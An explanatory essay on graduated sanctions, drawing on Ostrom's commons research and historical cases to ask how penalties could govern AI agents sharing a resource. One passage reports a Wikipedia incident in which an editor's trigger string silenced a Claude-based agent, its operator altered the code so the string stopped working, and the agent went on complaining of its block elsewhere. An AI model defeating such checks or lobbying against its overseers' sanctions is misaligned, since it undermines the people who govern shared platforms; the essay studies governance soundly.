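# Graduated Sanctions for AI Agents

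## What graduated sanctions are and what an AI agent is

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start light and increase with the seriousness of the offence, the offender's record, or both. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom repeatedly found them in communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries. Designers of systems in which AI agents share a resource have started to borrow the idea. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with its instructions, memory and permissions.

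*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes Japanese mountain villages where a guard who caught a villager on the common land out of season might demand only some cash and sake. The villager went on living beside the guard and the neighbours, and could expect a harsher penalty for doing it again. Suppose a platform suspends an AI agent for flooding a shared database with requests, and the agent's operator (the person or organisation that runs it) restarts it an hour later under a new account. The agent has the same model and task, but its memory contains no record of the suspension, and the platform treats its next offence as its first.

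### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom studied common-pool resources, which are hard to fence off and leave less for others whenever someone takes from them. For example, a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to another. She separated the resource system, such as a fishing ground, from the units people take out of it, such as tons of fish. A renewable resource lasts as long as average withdrawals do not exceed average replenishment. Her examples also included parking garages and mainframe computers, where the unit is processing time, so applying the concept to computing is a small step. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, extends it to the data, computing power and models behind AI. In this account, copying a dataset takes nothing from anyone, but hosting, documenting and curating it use up capacity and labour that other users also need.

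The communities in Ostrom's sample had very different rules, so she looked one level up, for features that the long-lived cases had in common. She found seven, plus an eighth for larger systems:

1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. **Fit with local conditions.** Limits on taking suit the place, and suit what users must contribute in labour, materials or money.
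3. **Collective choice.** Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** Rule-breakers are likely to face penalties matched to the offence.
6. **Conflict resolution.** Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. **Recognition of the right to organise.** Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to devise their own institutions.
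8. **Nested enterprises.** In larger systems, several layers of organisation share the work of governing.

Ostrom called the list "still quite speculative" and declined to claim that any item on it was necessary for success.

Under Ostrom's fifth principle, anyone who breaks the rules will probably face graduated penalties that vary with "the seriousness and context of the offense", imposed by fellow users, officials who answer to the users, or both. A company that suspends agents under terms it wrote alone has a sanction ladder, an ordered list of penalties such as warning, fine, suspension and expulsion, but the ladder is not enough to satisfy the principle, which also covers who imposes the penalties. Ostrom also found this principle working together with seven others, and a platform that copies the ladder does not automatically get the monitoring or shared rule-making that surrounded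 it in the villages.

### Growth by seriousness and growth by record

The 1990 wording mentions seriousness but covers the offender's history only with the word "context", although Ostrom's discussion makes clear that she expected monitors to penalize repeat offenders more heavily. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) adopted an updated wording that puts the history first. Penalties start very low and become stronger when a user breaks a rule repeatedly.

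A system can graduate sanctions by seriousness, by record, or by both. Under graduation by seriousness, stealing a truckload of timber brings a harsher penalty than stealing a branch, even if both thieves have clean histories. Whoever sets the penalty needs to know only about the act. Under graduation by record, stealing the same branch brings a harsher penalty the third time. This requires a record, which is the stored history of violations on which the next penalty depends. It also requires a way to match each new violation to the right history.

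Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, write graduation by record as a penalty that rises with the count of past violations:

$$S_t = f\left(\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \mathbb{I}(D_k)\right)$$

Here $S_t$ is the penalty at time $t$. The term $\mathbb{I}(D_k)$ equals 1 if the party broke the rule at time $k$ and 0 if it did not, so the sum counts violations, and $f$ increases with that count. A platform might set $f(0)$ to a warning, $f(1)$ to a one-day suspension, $f(2)$ to a one-month suspension and $f(3)$ to expulsion. The formula counts every violation, whereas a real record holds only the violations that somebody noticed and attributed, rightly or wrongly, to that party. A party that gets a new identity after each offence starts with an empty record each time, so its penalty stays at $f(0)$.

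A system can mix the two. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, including a ladder of sanctions that runs from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. A problem with submitted content moves an agent up the ladder a little, while coordinated manipulation or abuse of the system moves it up a lot. Johnson's simulation never used the ladder, so its effects are still untested.

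### The parts of an AI agent

"Punishing an agent" is an ambiguous phrase, because an agent is an assembly of parts and different people control them.

| Part | What it is | What a penalty can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that determine how the model turns input into output | Nothing, unless someone trains the model further |
| Instructions | Standing text that gives the agent its task and limits | The operator can rewrite them after a complaint |
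| Working context | The text the model is processing at the moment | A platform can put a warning there, which lasts only as long as the text stays |
| Stored memory | Notes and files that the agent's software saves and feeds back later | A saved warning can reach later sessions, unless someone wipes it |
| Tools and permissions | The accounts, keys and functions through which the agent acts | A platform can slow, suspend or revoke the ones it grants |
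| Operator | The person or organisation that runs the agent | Others can notify, fine or sue the operator |

A platform directly controls only the permissions it grants and the text it sends. It can affect everything else in the table only through somebody else, usually the operator.

An episode on Wikipedia in March 2026 showed that these parts are separate. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an account of that name was writing articles with Claude, Anthropic's language model, which ran inside a piece of agent software called OpenClaw. One volunteer editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude-based systems, and the agent went silent. Another blocked the account. Days later, on the one page the account could still edit, the editor who had blocked it asked what the agent was for, and it replied at length. An editor tried the string again,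 but it failed. The public history of the agent's code contained evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. After the agent posted a complaint about an editor's conduct, the account lost access to that page too.

Nothing the editors did changed Claude's weights. The measure that worked through the agent's context lasted until the operator patched the software, while the block on the agent's account held. After the block, the agent kept posting elsewhere, on a blog and on a social network for AI agents.

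### Deterrence, containment and prevention

A penalty can reduce harm in more than one way. Deterrence means reducing violations by making the expected cost of a violation exceed its gain. Li and colleagues give the condition as

$$\gamma S > T - R$$

where $\gamma$ is the probability of detection, $S$ the size of the penalty, $T$ the payoff from breaking the rule while others keep it, and $R$ the payoff when everyone keeps it. If breaking the rule yields 10 and keeping it yields 6, and half of all violators get caught, the penalty has to exceed 8. Better detection allows a lighter penalty: at a detection rate of 80%, anything above 5 will do.

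If the first penalty on a sanction ladder is a warning, $S$ is close to zero and this inequality fails for any real temptation. A warning can still deter, but only because it moves the offender one rung closer to penalties that hurt. This requires a connection between the party that got the warning and the party that chooses next time. In a village, the same person does both. With an agent, the connection might run through its stored memory or through an operator who reads the notices, and it might not exist at all.

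Containment means reducing harm by limiting what a violator can do next, whether or not it responds to the penalty. Johnson's proposal relies on containment for agents that keep no memory and operators who do not answer. A rate limit slows further abuse, and suspending a privilege caps the damage. The same suspension may deter one agent but only contain another. Any effect that would remain if the offender never learned of the penalty is containment. A warning would then achieve nothing, but a suspension would still work for as long as the platform could recognise the agent.

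Prevention blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compares prevention with deterrence in a simulated town of AI agents, where software could block a theft or an assault instead of punishing it later. Prevention doesn't require a record of past offences or an offender who learns from punishment, but it does require a rule exact enough for a program to apply. Such a rule is easy to write for a limit of 100 requests an hour but hard to write for a ban on misleading other agents.

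Researchers studying rule-governed software agents drew a similar distinction well before language models. *Institutional AI (2026)* describes it as one between "regimentation", hard limits on what an agent can do, and "enforcement", monitoring and sanctions. Containment doesn't fit neatly into either category. A violation triggers it, as with any sanction, but once in place it works like a hard limit that applies to one party.

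### Penalties in training and penalties in use

Developers also speak of penalising a model during training, which is different from sanctioning an agent. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs like the low-scoring ones less probable. This works even if the model does not remember the episode or care about it, because the change is in the weights and in every copy made from them.

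A penalty on a deployed agent changes a permission, a record or some text, but not the model's weights. A warning may well alter what the model does next, since models respond to the text in their context, but the effect ends when the warning is removed. The penalty also applies to only one agent, so suspending one account does not affect a thousand others that run on the same model.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues similarly distinguish "intrinsic" guardrails, which shape what a model is disposed to do, from "external" ones, which limit what the agent is able to do regardless of its disposition. They consider intrinsic guardrails useful but not a guarantee. Different parties also tend to control the two kinds. Wikipedia's editors could block an account, but they could not retrain Claude. A developer could in principle train the next version on reports of violations, so that a penalty during use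 led to one in training. But that is the developer's decision, and the platform where the violation occurred cannot compel it by escalating sanctions against the agent.

### What agents may lack

People in the communities Ostrom studied farmed the same plots year after year and expected their children to inherit them, so they had good reason to protect their reputations as reliable neighbours. A villager caught breaking a rule lost some of that reputation as well as paying the fine, so even a fine that looked trivial could be part of a fairly heavy penalty.

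Without those conditions, the purpose of a light first penalty is unclear. AI agents "do not fear punishment, they may not remember it", as Hyland-Wood and colleagues put it, and they act from a prompt and a profile instead of from interests of their own. Johnson similarly notes that an agent sanctioned in one round may have no awareness of it in the next, and adds that losing an identity has little social consequence for an agent. The worry is that agents lack the social ties, memory and stake in a reputation that made mild penalties work. If so, a warning would let an agent break a rule once without consequence, and graduated sanctions would only reduce the penalties for its early violations.

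However, agents can have each of these things to some degree, and memory is the clearest case. The agents in Emergence World, the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt for their experiments, have three kinds of memory. TomWikiAssist evidently kept some record of its block too. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its blog: "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply." Another post described the original block as "Fair", according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). These posts are decent evidence that a penalty can affect an agent's later output. But the operator said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the posts are poor evidence that it had anything at stake.

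Designers can build in reputation too. Johnson's protocol gives each agent a score of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, with both numbers starting at 1. Good outcomes raise $\alpha$, while rejected contributions and sanctions raise $\beta$. If each outcome adds one, an agent with eight good outcomes and no bad ones scores 0.90, and a single sanction lowers that to about 0.82. The score affects how much the agent's vote counts and which roles it may hold, even if the agent never changes its behaviour in response. Whether agents do act differently to protect such a score is an empirical question. Social ties are harder to supply, and often only the operator has anything like a villager's ties.

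People have drawn four different conclusions about penalties for agents. The first is that escalating penalties can govern agents if the rules are public and enforcement is reliable. *Institutional AI* applies this approach to collusion between simulated firms run by language models. The second is that penalties should contain agents without relying on deterrence. Johnson comes close to this view, but keeps deterrence for agents that remember and operators who pay attention. The third, favoured by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, is to block harmful actions in advance, at the point where one agent's action would affect another. The fourth is that penalties should fall on the people and firms behind the agents. The upper rungs of Johnson's ladder partly reflect this view, since the protocol notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix the fault.

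## How light first penalties work in long-lived commons

Whether a mild first penalty makes sense for AI agents depends partly on how such penalties worked in the villages that used them. In most of Ostrom's long-lived cases, the fine was far smaller than the gain from breaking the rule. Stealing water in a dry Spanish summer could save a whole season's crop, while a thief the guards caught might pay a few pennies. Fear of the fines cannot by itself explain why people mostly kept these rules.

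### Pennies, sake and lost land

The best figures come from the *huertas* of eastern Spain, irrigated districts where farmers share canals. Eighty-four irrigators from two canals near Valencia met on 29 May 1435 and approved written rules on who had rights to the water, how to share it in bad years and what fines to charge. The farmers of each canal elect a head, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal himself. For centuries Valencia's syndics have met on Thursdays outside the cathedral to judge disputes over water.

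The similar huerta of Castellón kept books of its fines, and those for 1443 and 1486 survive, with 441 and 499 entries. Ostrom uses them to estimate how often farmers stole water. About 1,000 households each had a turn roughly every two weeks, which gave them some 25,000 chances to steal in a year. Around 200 of each year's fines were for taking water illegally, a recorded theft rate of 0.8%. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if they missed three out of four, the true rate would have been only about 3%.

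Castellón's rules authorised heavy fines, but the fines officials actually charged came to "a few pennies at the most", according to the historian Thomas Glick, whose archival work Ostrom relies on. The fines varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the farmer's ability to pay. That list does not include past offences, so Castellón is good evidence for light penalties and for leniency in hard times, but not for penalties that rise with repeat offences. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appear in the book only once. However, one quarrelsome man faced 13 accusations of theft in 1486 alone, which suggests that farmers did not quickly lose their water for repeat offences.

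For a real ladder, the Japanese villages are the better case. Ostrom took them from the political scientist Margaret McKean, who studied Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka (Ostrom's book also has "Yamanoka"), near Mount Fuji. Villagers there cut thatch, animal fodder and firewood on common land, and some areas stayed closed until the headman announced an opening day. In Hirano, young men on horseback served as "detectives" for a year at a time. Nagaike rotated the job among all eligible men. Yamanaka had no detectives, but anyone could report an offence. McKean (1992), in *Making the Commons Work*, describes these steps:

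1. The detectives took the offender's harvest, tools and horse on the spot. To get the tools and horse back, he apologised and paid a fine, usually a bottle or two of sake.
2. If the offence was larger or the apology unsatisfactory, the head of his household, his group of neighbouring households or his temple priest apologised for him and offered a larger fine.
3. If that failed, the village ostracised him by degrees. Neighbours first stopped socialising with him and later stopped trading with him, though they would still help at a funeral or a fire.
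4. The last resort was banishment.

Ostrom describes these penalties as escalating with the offender's past behaviour. In McKean's account, they escalated mostly when the offender refused to make amends. The only case of ostracism in the three villages began when a man cut grass on a compulsory village holiday. This did no harm to the land, and an apology would have settled it, but he was a village elder and former headman, and he insisted that the rule did not apply to him. He ended up doing all his trading in distant towns, and the village finally stopped helping him even with fires and funerals.

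The offender also lost what he had cut, so the first penalty was larger than the sake alone. Suppose a load of grass is worth 10 and patrols catch nine intruders in ten. If intruders could keep the grass, the fine would have to exceed about 11 to make trespassing unprofitable on average. If they lose the grass when caught, a fine of a little over 1 is enough. So a small fine can deter trespassing when combined with seizure and close patrols. If patrols caught only half of the intruders, the fine would have to exceed 10 even with seizure. Some goods also can't be seized, such as water that has soaked into a field.

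McKean warns that it is hard to know how well the villagers obeyed, because loyal villagers are reluctant to discuss violations. Some offences were so routine that, just before opening days, the detectives collected more sake than they could drink and had to give it away. They also overlooked some repeated offences in return for personal favours. Still, McKean judges that violations by residents were usually minor and never threatened the land.

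On the Philippine island of Luzon, farmers belong to irrigation societies called *zanjeras*. Nine of these societies jointly maintain a 100-metre dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock, which the river destroys every rainy season, sometimes three or four times. In 1980 the average working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour and missed a little over two. Absentees owed fines. Members of five societies paid theirs in full, and only one society had serious trouble collecting. By-laws usually allowed a society to go much further and suspend or expel a member and confiscate his land, which was a frightening prospect in an area with many landless people.

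Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, fits the pattern of light first penalties least well. A 1517 rule bars citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed over the winter. Ostrom calls the fines for breaking it "substantial" and mentions no milder first step. The official who levied a fine could keep half of it. Cheating was difficult anyway, because the herdsmen on the mountain counted each family's cows on arrival to work out its share of the cheese.

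These cases are stronger evidence for low fines than for penalties that increase with the offender's record. Ostrom also chose them because they had lasted, so they can't show that light penalties were why they lasted. Experiments and wider historical records are better ways to test that.

### Quasi-voluntary compliance

Ostrom explains the good behaviour with a term from the political scientist Margaret Levi, whose *Of Rule and Revenue* is about taxation. Quasi-voluntary compliance means choosing to follow a rule as long as most others follow it and violators usually face consequences. Most taxpayers pay without being directly forced to, but their compliance is only quasi-voluntary because the state can punish the evaders it catches. In Levi's account, people pay as long as they believe that the ruler will keep his side of the bargain and that others are paying too. The threat of punishment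 makes them more confident that few others are evading tax.

In Ostrom's cases, no outside authority was present enough to assure users that others were following the rules, so the users had to assure each other. An irrigator is willing to wait for his turn if nearly everyone else does, but he has no published figures on water theft, so he has to watch. If he sees no theft, he concludes that waiting is safe. If he catches a normally reliable neighbour taking water to save a dying crop, he can put it down to a bad year, accept that a small fine is enough, and go on waiting. If he catches the same man again and again, he has reason to press for a heavier penalty, and to reconsider his own restraint if nothing happens. A heavier penalty for a persistent offender therefore protects other people's willingness to comply, even if it never reforms the offender.

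Ostrom argues that monitoring a commons often took little effort and brought private rewards. This is her reply to an objection she takes from the social theorist Jon Elster, that punishing somebody uses up the punisher's time and goodwill while everyone shares the benefit, so each villager should prefer to leave the policing to others. In a rotation system, for example, the next farmer is already standing by the canal, eager to start, so the farmer before him can hardly run over time unnoticed. Guards and detectives kept some of the fines and gained prestige from doing the job well. They could also lose the job if they slacked, because the other users watched them.

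People who watch their neighbours also learn how common cheating is, which they need to know to decide whether their own restraint is sensible. Watching is useful in this way even when they catch nobody.

One person's observations give only a rough estimate of how often a neighbour steals. A farmer who watches 25 of his neighbour's turns in a year has more than a one-in-four chance of seeing no theft, even if the neighbour steals on one turn in 20. Gossip and public hearings improve the estimate by pooling what everyone saw. At Castellón, roughly a third of the irrigators dealt with a guard each year, so news about enforcement reached people regularly.

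The villages tolerated many violations, whereas earlier game-theoretic models assumed that a single one would end everyone's cooperation. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in Yamanaka broke the rules, sneaking out at night and using forbidden tools, and witnesses said nothing because they thought the hardship would pass. McKean points out that Yamanaka also had access to a second, much larger common. In the village of Shiwa, by contrast, one broken dike during a drought could do great damage. All the adult men, including the official guards, patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over.

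More systematic evidence backs Ostrom's emphasis on monitoring. In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom (2005) reports a comparison of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries. Forests were in better condition where the group regularly monitored and sanctioned its members, regardless of how close-knit the group was, how much it depended on the forest and whether it had a formal organisation. This is a correlation, and it concerns how regularly groups enforced their rules, not whether their penalties needed to escalate.

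### Why penalties are selective and adjustable

In *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, the economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau (1996) examine why sanction systems take the form they do, starting from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by cheating whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all cheat. Players who expect to keep meeting can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats.

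The threat to retaliate by overfishing works badly in a large group. If one of a hundred fishermen takes too much, the other 99 can punish him within the game only by overfishing too, which ruins the fishery for everyone. A fine punishes only the fisherman who took too much.

The game also gives players only two moves, cooperating and cheating, so they cannot enquire, warn or make a mild threat. Real people make mistakes, and a farmer facing a failed harvest may break a rule he normally accepts. If every lapse triggers full retaliation, a run of bad luck can destroy the arrangement. A group that can respond mildly at first, and more firmly later if it has to, can survive such lapses.

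But why would anyone pay a fine with no police officer to collect it? Baland and Platteau's answer is that paying can be cheaper than leaving. In symbols, a member will pay a fine $F$ voluntarily only if

$$F \le V_{\text{stay}} - V_{\text{leave}}$$

where $V_{\text{stay}}$ is the value of the future income he can expect as a cooperating member and $V_{\text{leave}}$ the value of his best alternative outside. If staying is worth 100 and leaving is worth 70, the group can charge up to 30. A villager with nowhere else to farm would put up with a very large fine. Somebody who could leave and rejoin the next day under a new name would pay almost nothing.

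The group's incentives also limit its threats. The threat of expulsion frightens an offender only if he believes the others would carry it out. Users of an overcrowded pasture may be glad to see somebody go, but a group that needs every member's labour may prefer to forgive him, and he can exploit that. The zanjeras needed a great deal of labour for their dam, but they could still threaten expulsion credibly because so many landless people wanted a place.

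Baland and Platteau also see a danger in letting individuals punish. A villager with a grudge can invent an offence, especially if he collects the compensation. At Castellón the accuser received a third of the fine, and farmers brought roughly a third of the cases. The danger exists in small communities too, because people who know each other well have more to envy or resent. Baland and Platteau therefore think even a village may need a central authority to run its sanctions, provided the members consider that authority fair. They still leave room for informal judgement, because no written rule can foresee every circumstance.

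First penalties vary widely among long-lived commons. Salmon fishermen at Teelin Bay in Ireland have no formal penalties. Nobody has the authority to reprimand a man who fishes out of turn, but he faces a lot of pointed gossip, which is usually enough. In Kottapalle, a village in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the fine for a stray animal caught at night is a day's field wage, and fines for water offences are much higher. The village pays its field guards less than a labourer's daily wage but lets them keep the small fines, which gives them a strong reason to collect.

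Guards improve compliance on average. In Shui Yan Tang's survey of irrigation systems, farmers routinely followed the rules in 13 of the 14 farmer-owned systems with guards, but in only 5 of the 11 without. Baland and Platteau point out that Tang did not control for the size of the systems.

Cheating can be common even where enforcement is well run. Arun Agrawal studied six villages in the Himalayan foothills of northern India that manage their own forests. People routinely cut grass and branches and grazed their animals illegally, even in villages with relatively strict monitoring. Baland and Platteau explain this as an equilibrium. Guards cannot watch every part of a scattered forest all the time, so users occasionally risk breaking the rules, and more monitoring reduces violations without ending them. The villages that invested more in enforcement did have healthier forests. Still, not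 every commons with guards can expect a theft rate as low as Castellón's, which was around 1%.

### What a light first penalty does

The first penalty is often too small to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule, but it can still help in several ways, each of which requires something different from the offender.

The offender learns from a light first penalty, such as a bottle of sake, that the rule applies to what he did and that somebody saw him. Ostrom's 2005 book treats giving this information to the offender and the community as the main purpose of the first sanction. He also learns that others who break the rule would probably get caught, so he has less reason to think that he is the only one following it. These effects depend on him remembering the incident in the next dry spell, because the penalty itself is small.

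The offender's neighbours also learn from the penalty that enforcement works, and this hardly depends on what kind of person he is. They also want to know whether they can trust him again, and an apology can help reassure them. The forest councils in Agrawal's villages often excused even repeat offenders from their fines in return for a written or public apology, which confirmed the council's authority in front of everyone. But an apology is reassuring only if the offender cares about his standing, so that apologising is hard for him and going back on the apology would hurt him.

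A light penalty also allows for error and hardship. In Hirano, a detective once found thirty people in a closed area, including the heads of some leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetable trellises because they believed the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village told them to make a donation to its school. A standard heavy fine would have punished them for what may have been the headman's mistake, and Ostrom expects such fines to breed resentment and further rule-breaking. This kind of leniency requires that offenders can explain themselves and that others can check the explanation. In a small village they usually could, since they knew whose crops were failing. But discretion can also hide favouritism. In some of the Indian villages, biased reporting let members of dominant castes break the rules freely, and the resentment drove members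 of lower castes to break them too.

A light penalty keeps the offender in the group, where he continues to contribute labour and has a reason to follow the rules. A zanjera that expelled a man for one missed workday would lose all his later workdays. Light penalties only make sense if the offender will still be there next season, can be identified as the same person, and values membership more than leaving.

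Finally, people take a small fine seriously because harsher penalties can follow. Giving the bottle of sake settled a matter that could otherwise end in ostracism, which meant losing irrigation water as well as company. In the Marovo area of the Solomon Islands, people who fish where they have no right to may at first get only a stern talking-to. Habitual trespassers face public shaming and sometimes demands for compensation, and the most notorious can lose their status as kin, along with the fishing and land rights that come with it. For such a threat to work, offenders must remember the earlier penalty and have income or rights that the group can take away. The group must also be able to recognise repeat offenders.

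The table below omits the seizure of illegal harvests because it works on anyone the guards catch in time, regardless of what that person remembers or cares about.

| What the light penalty does | Example | What it needs from the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Informs him of the rule and that somebody saw him | A few pennies' fine at Castellón | Memory that lasts until the next temptation |
| Reassures the others | A public apology to an Indian forest council | Care for his standing |
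| Forgives error and hardship | A donation to the school in Hirano | Ability to explain himself in a way others can check |
| Keeps him in the group | A fine for a missed workday in a zanjera | Continued membership that is worth more to him than leaving |
| Holds heavier penalties in reserve | Sake first, ostracism later | Memory, a lasting identity, and income or rights at stake |

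## Whether graduated penalties outperform strict ones

Finding out whether graduated penalties helped Ostrom's commons last requires comparing those commons with ones that failed, or groups under graduated penalties with groups under strict ones. A strict penalty is the same for every offence, whatever the offender has done before. It can be small, like a fixed parking fine, or draconian, meaning close to the maximum from the start. The evidence modestly favours graduated penalties. The best argument for them is that they do less damage when an accusation is false, even for offenders that penalties don't deter.

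### Commons that lasted and commons that failed

The widest comparison comes from Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They gathered 91 studies that bore on Ostrom's principles and coded 77 separate cases. For each case they recorded whether the users had managed the resource successfully and whether each principle held, and they left a blank where the study was silent or ambiguous. For graduated sanctions, 36 cases had both entries:

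| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions | 13 | 7 |
| No graduated sanctions | 4 | 12 |

Among the commons with graduated sanctions, 65% succeeded, compared with 25% of those without. If graduated sanctions and success were unrelated, an association this strong would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The association is 0.40 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is fairly weak next to some other principles. Having monitors who are users themselves or answer to users has an association of 0.79 with success. Of the 28 commons with such monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with only 2 of the 10 without.

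The table doesn't isolate the effect of graduation, because the bottom row can include commons with no penalties as well as those with flat fines, so part of the gap may be the benefit of enforcing rules. Ghate and Nagendra, whose work Cox and colleagues cite, compared three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra. All three had graduated penalties on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly.

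The condition of a commons can also affect how its users enforce the rules. In a study of 95 Indian forest systems, Agrawal and Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition. They attributed this to villages hiring guards and imposing more fines when the forest is already degraded. If commons in poor condition are also more likely to adopt sanction ladders, the table understates how much the ladders help.

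Written rules from several centuries suggest that graduated sanctions were less common than Ostrom's list implies. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, coded the rules of 24 historical commons: 10 in what is now the Netherlands, 7 in Spain and 7 in England. Sanctions appeared in 42% of the Dutch rule-making decisions, 45% of the Spanish ones and 79% of the English ones. The share of graduated sanctions was 7% in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and zero in England.

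The Dutch graduated penalties that did exist look much like those Ostrom described. In 1621 the commoners of Exel set a fine of 6 stuivers for each sheep above a member's limit, and double that for a second offence. At Raalterwoold in 1806, the fine for gathering manure was 2 guilders the first time, 6 the second, and 12 each time after that. At Coevorden an owner who put unbranded animals on the common paid one daalder, paid another if they were still unbranded after eight days, and lost the animals after a third warning.

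Spanish commons also adjusted their penalties, but by other criteria. About 27% of their sanctions varied with the circumstances or the person. A fine might depend on whether the offence happened by day or night, or on the offender's rank.

De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions did not play an important role. They suspect that self-government reduced the need for penalties of any kind. Dutch commoners made their own rules at annual meetings and may have understood the reasons for them better, whereas English commoners lived under manorial courts over which they had less control. However, the sample has the same weakness as Ostrom's, since all 24 commons were long-lived. Commons could survive for a long time with hardly any written graduated sanctions, but that doesn't mean such sanctions were useless. Archives also miss informal penalties, and a custom like the Japanese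 detectives' bottle of sake might never have been written down.

### A laboratory test

In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) compared two forms of penalty, graduated and strict, in a common-pool resource game in which participants sanctioned each other. Sanctions scaled to a participant's record were more effective in the long term than strict ones.

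This is the most direct evidence that graduation by record works among people. It makes sense that the advantage would appear late, since the harsher penalties don't apply until somebody has a record. But laboratory participants can remember earlier rounds and know they will face the consequences in later ones, so the result may not extend to an agent that starts each session afresh.

The experiment also compared sanctions that participants chose with sanctions that the experimenters imposed. People might see a rule they chose as more legitimate and follow it more willingly. The results only partly supported this idea, so it is unclear how much platforms lose by writing their own terms without a vote.

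The type of resource may also matter. Shin and colleagues found that fishing groups in South Korea needed graduated sanctions to manage the resource successfully if they harvested mobile species, but not if they harvested stationary ones. *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024) cites this as a sign that no single type of sanction suits every commons.

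### Fines that rise with the number of cheats

Mathematical models can compare penalty systems under identical conditions, but they often define "graduated" in their own way. *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) bases the fine on how many members of a group are currently cheating rather than on an offender's record.

The model represents a problem like climate change. Individuals meet in groups of four, and each has 1 unit of wealth and may contribute 0.1 of it. If fewer than three contribute, everyone in the group may lose all their remaining wealth, with a set probability. Some contributors also pay a tax to fund an institution that fines non-contributors. Over time, individuals copy strategies that earn more and occasionally switch strategies at random.

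Under the strict policy, the fine and the tax are fixed. Under the graduated policy, both follow an S-shaped curve:

$$p(j) \propto \frac{1}{1+e^{-g\,[\,j-(N-n)\,]}}$$

Here $j$ is the number of non-contributors in the group, $N$ the group's size, $n$ the number of contributors it needs, and $g$ the steepness of the curve. With $N=4$, $n=3$ and $g=2.5$, a lone non-contributor pays half of the maximum fine, while two non-contributors each pay about 92% of it. Couto and colleagues set the average graduated fine over all group compositions equal to the strict fine, so the comparison is about the curve's shape.

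When the risk of disaster was low, graduating both the fine and the tax more than tripled the share of groups that reached their target. Graduating the fine alone produced more contributors but hardly any more supporters of the institution. Graduating the tax increased support. The tax falls to about 8% of its maximum in a group where everyone contributes, so people pay little to maintain the institution when there is no one to fine.

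This is good evidence for enforcement that costs less when violations are rare, but weak evidence for light first penalties. When the two fines are equal on average, the graduated fine is heavier than the strict one in groups with many cheats, which helps a population escape widespread cheating. The villagers of Yamanaka did the opposite in the 1930s and let widespread violations pass.

Other models give conflicting results about which form is better. Couto and colleagues cite work by Iwasa and Lee in which fines that grow with the size of the offence maximise total welfare. They also cite a network model by Shimao and Nakamaru in which individuals interact with their neighbours and stricter punishment works better.

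### Fines that a planner discovers

Zosh and colleagues asked whether graduated fines would emerge without being built in. In their simulation, four users each choose a harvest from 0 to 5. Each unit is worth 1 to whoever takes it, but the damage from harvesting falls on all four equally. The group does best when each user takes 2, but selfish users learn to take 5 if left alone.

A modest fine is enough to deter fully rational users. If the others take 2, a user who takes 3 gains one unit but bears a small part of the extra damage, for a net gain of about 0.75. A fine of 0.75 cancels that gain. The same calculation gives fines of 1.49 for taking 4 and 2.22 for taking 5. These fines rise with the harvest by slightly smaller steps each time, whereas Zosh and colleagues reserve the word "graduated" for fines that start low and rise by larger and larger steps.

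The simulated users, however, are not fully rational. They try out harvests, keep a running average of what each one earned, and experiment less over time. A search program called the "planner" tests schedules of fines on these users and keeps the one that yields the highest total welfare. The table shows the resulting fine for each harvest. The last column shows what share of the welfare lost to selfish harvesting the fines recover.

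| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Welfare recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical fines, applied to learning users | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 2.22 | 15% |
| Planner, users judge each harvest separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 2.13 | 2.42 | 91% |
| Planner, users generalise to similar harvests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.70 | 10 | 92% |
| Planner, users generalise and get the fines back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 10 | 9.99 | Not reported |
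| Voting, users generalise | 0.05 | 2.70 | 0.01 | 2.92 | 1.75 | 5.53 | 81% |

Only the third row comes close to graduated fines. Users in that row assume that similar harvests have similar consequences, so a huge fine for taking 3 could also deter them from taking 2, the amount the group wants. A huge fine for taking 5 is less likely to do this because 5 is further from 2. Even this schedule doesn't fully fit the definition, because the fine rises less from 3 to 4 than from 2 to 3.

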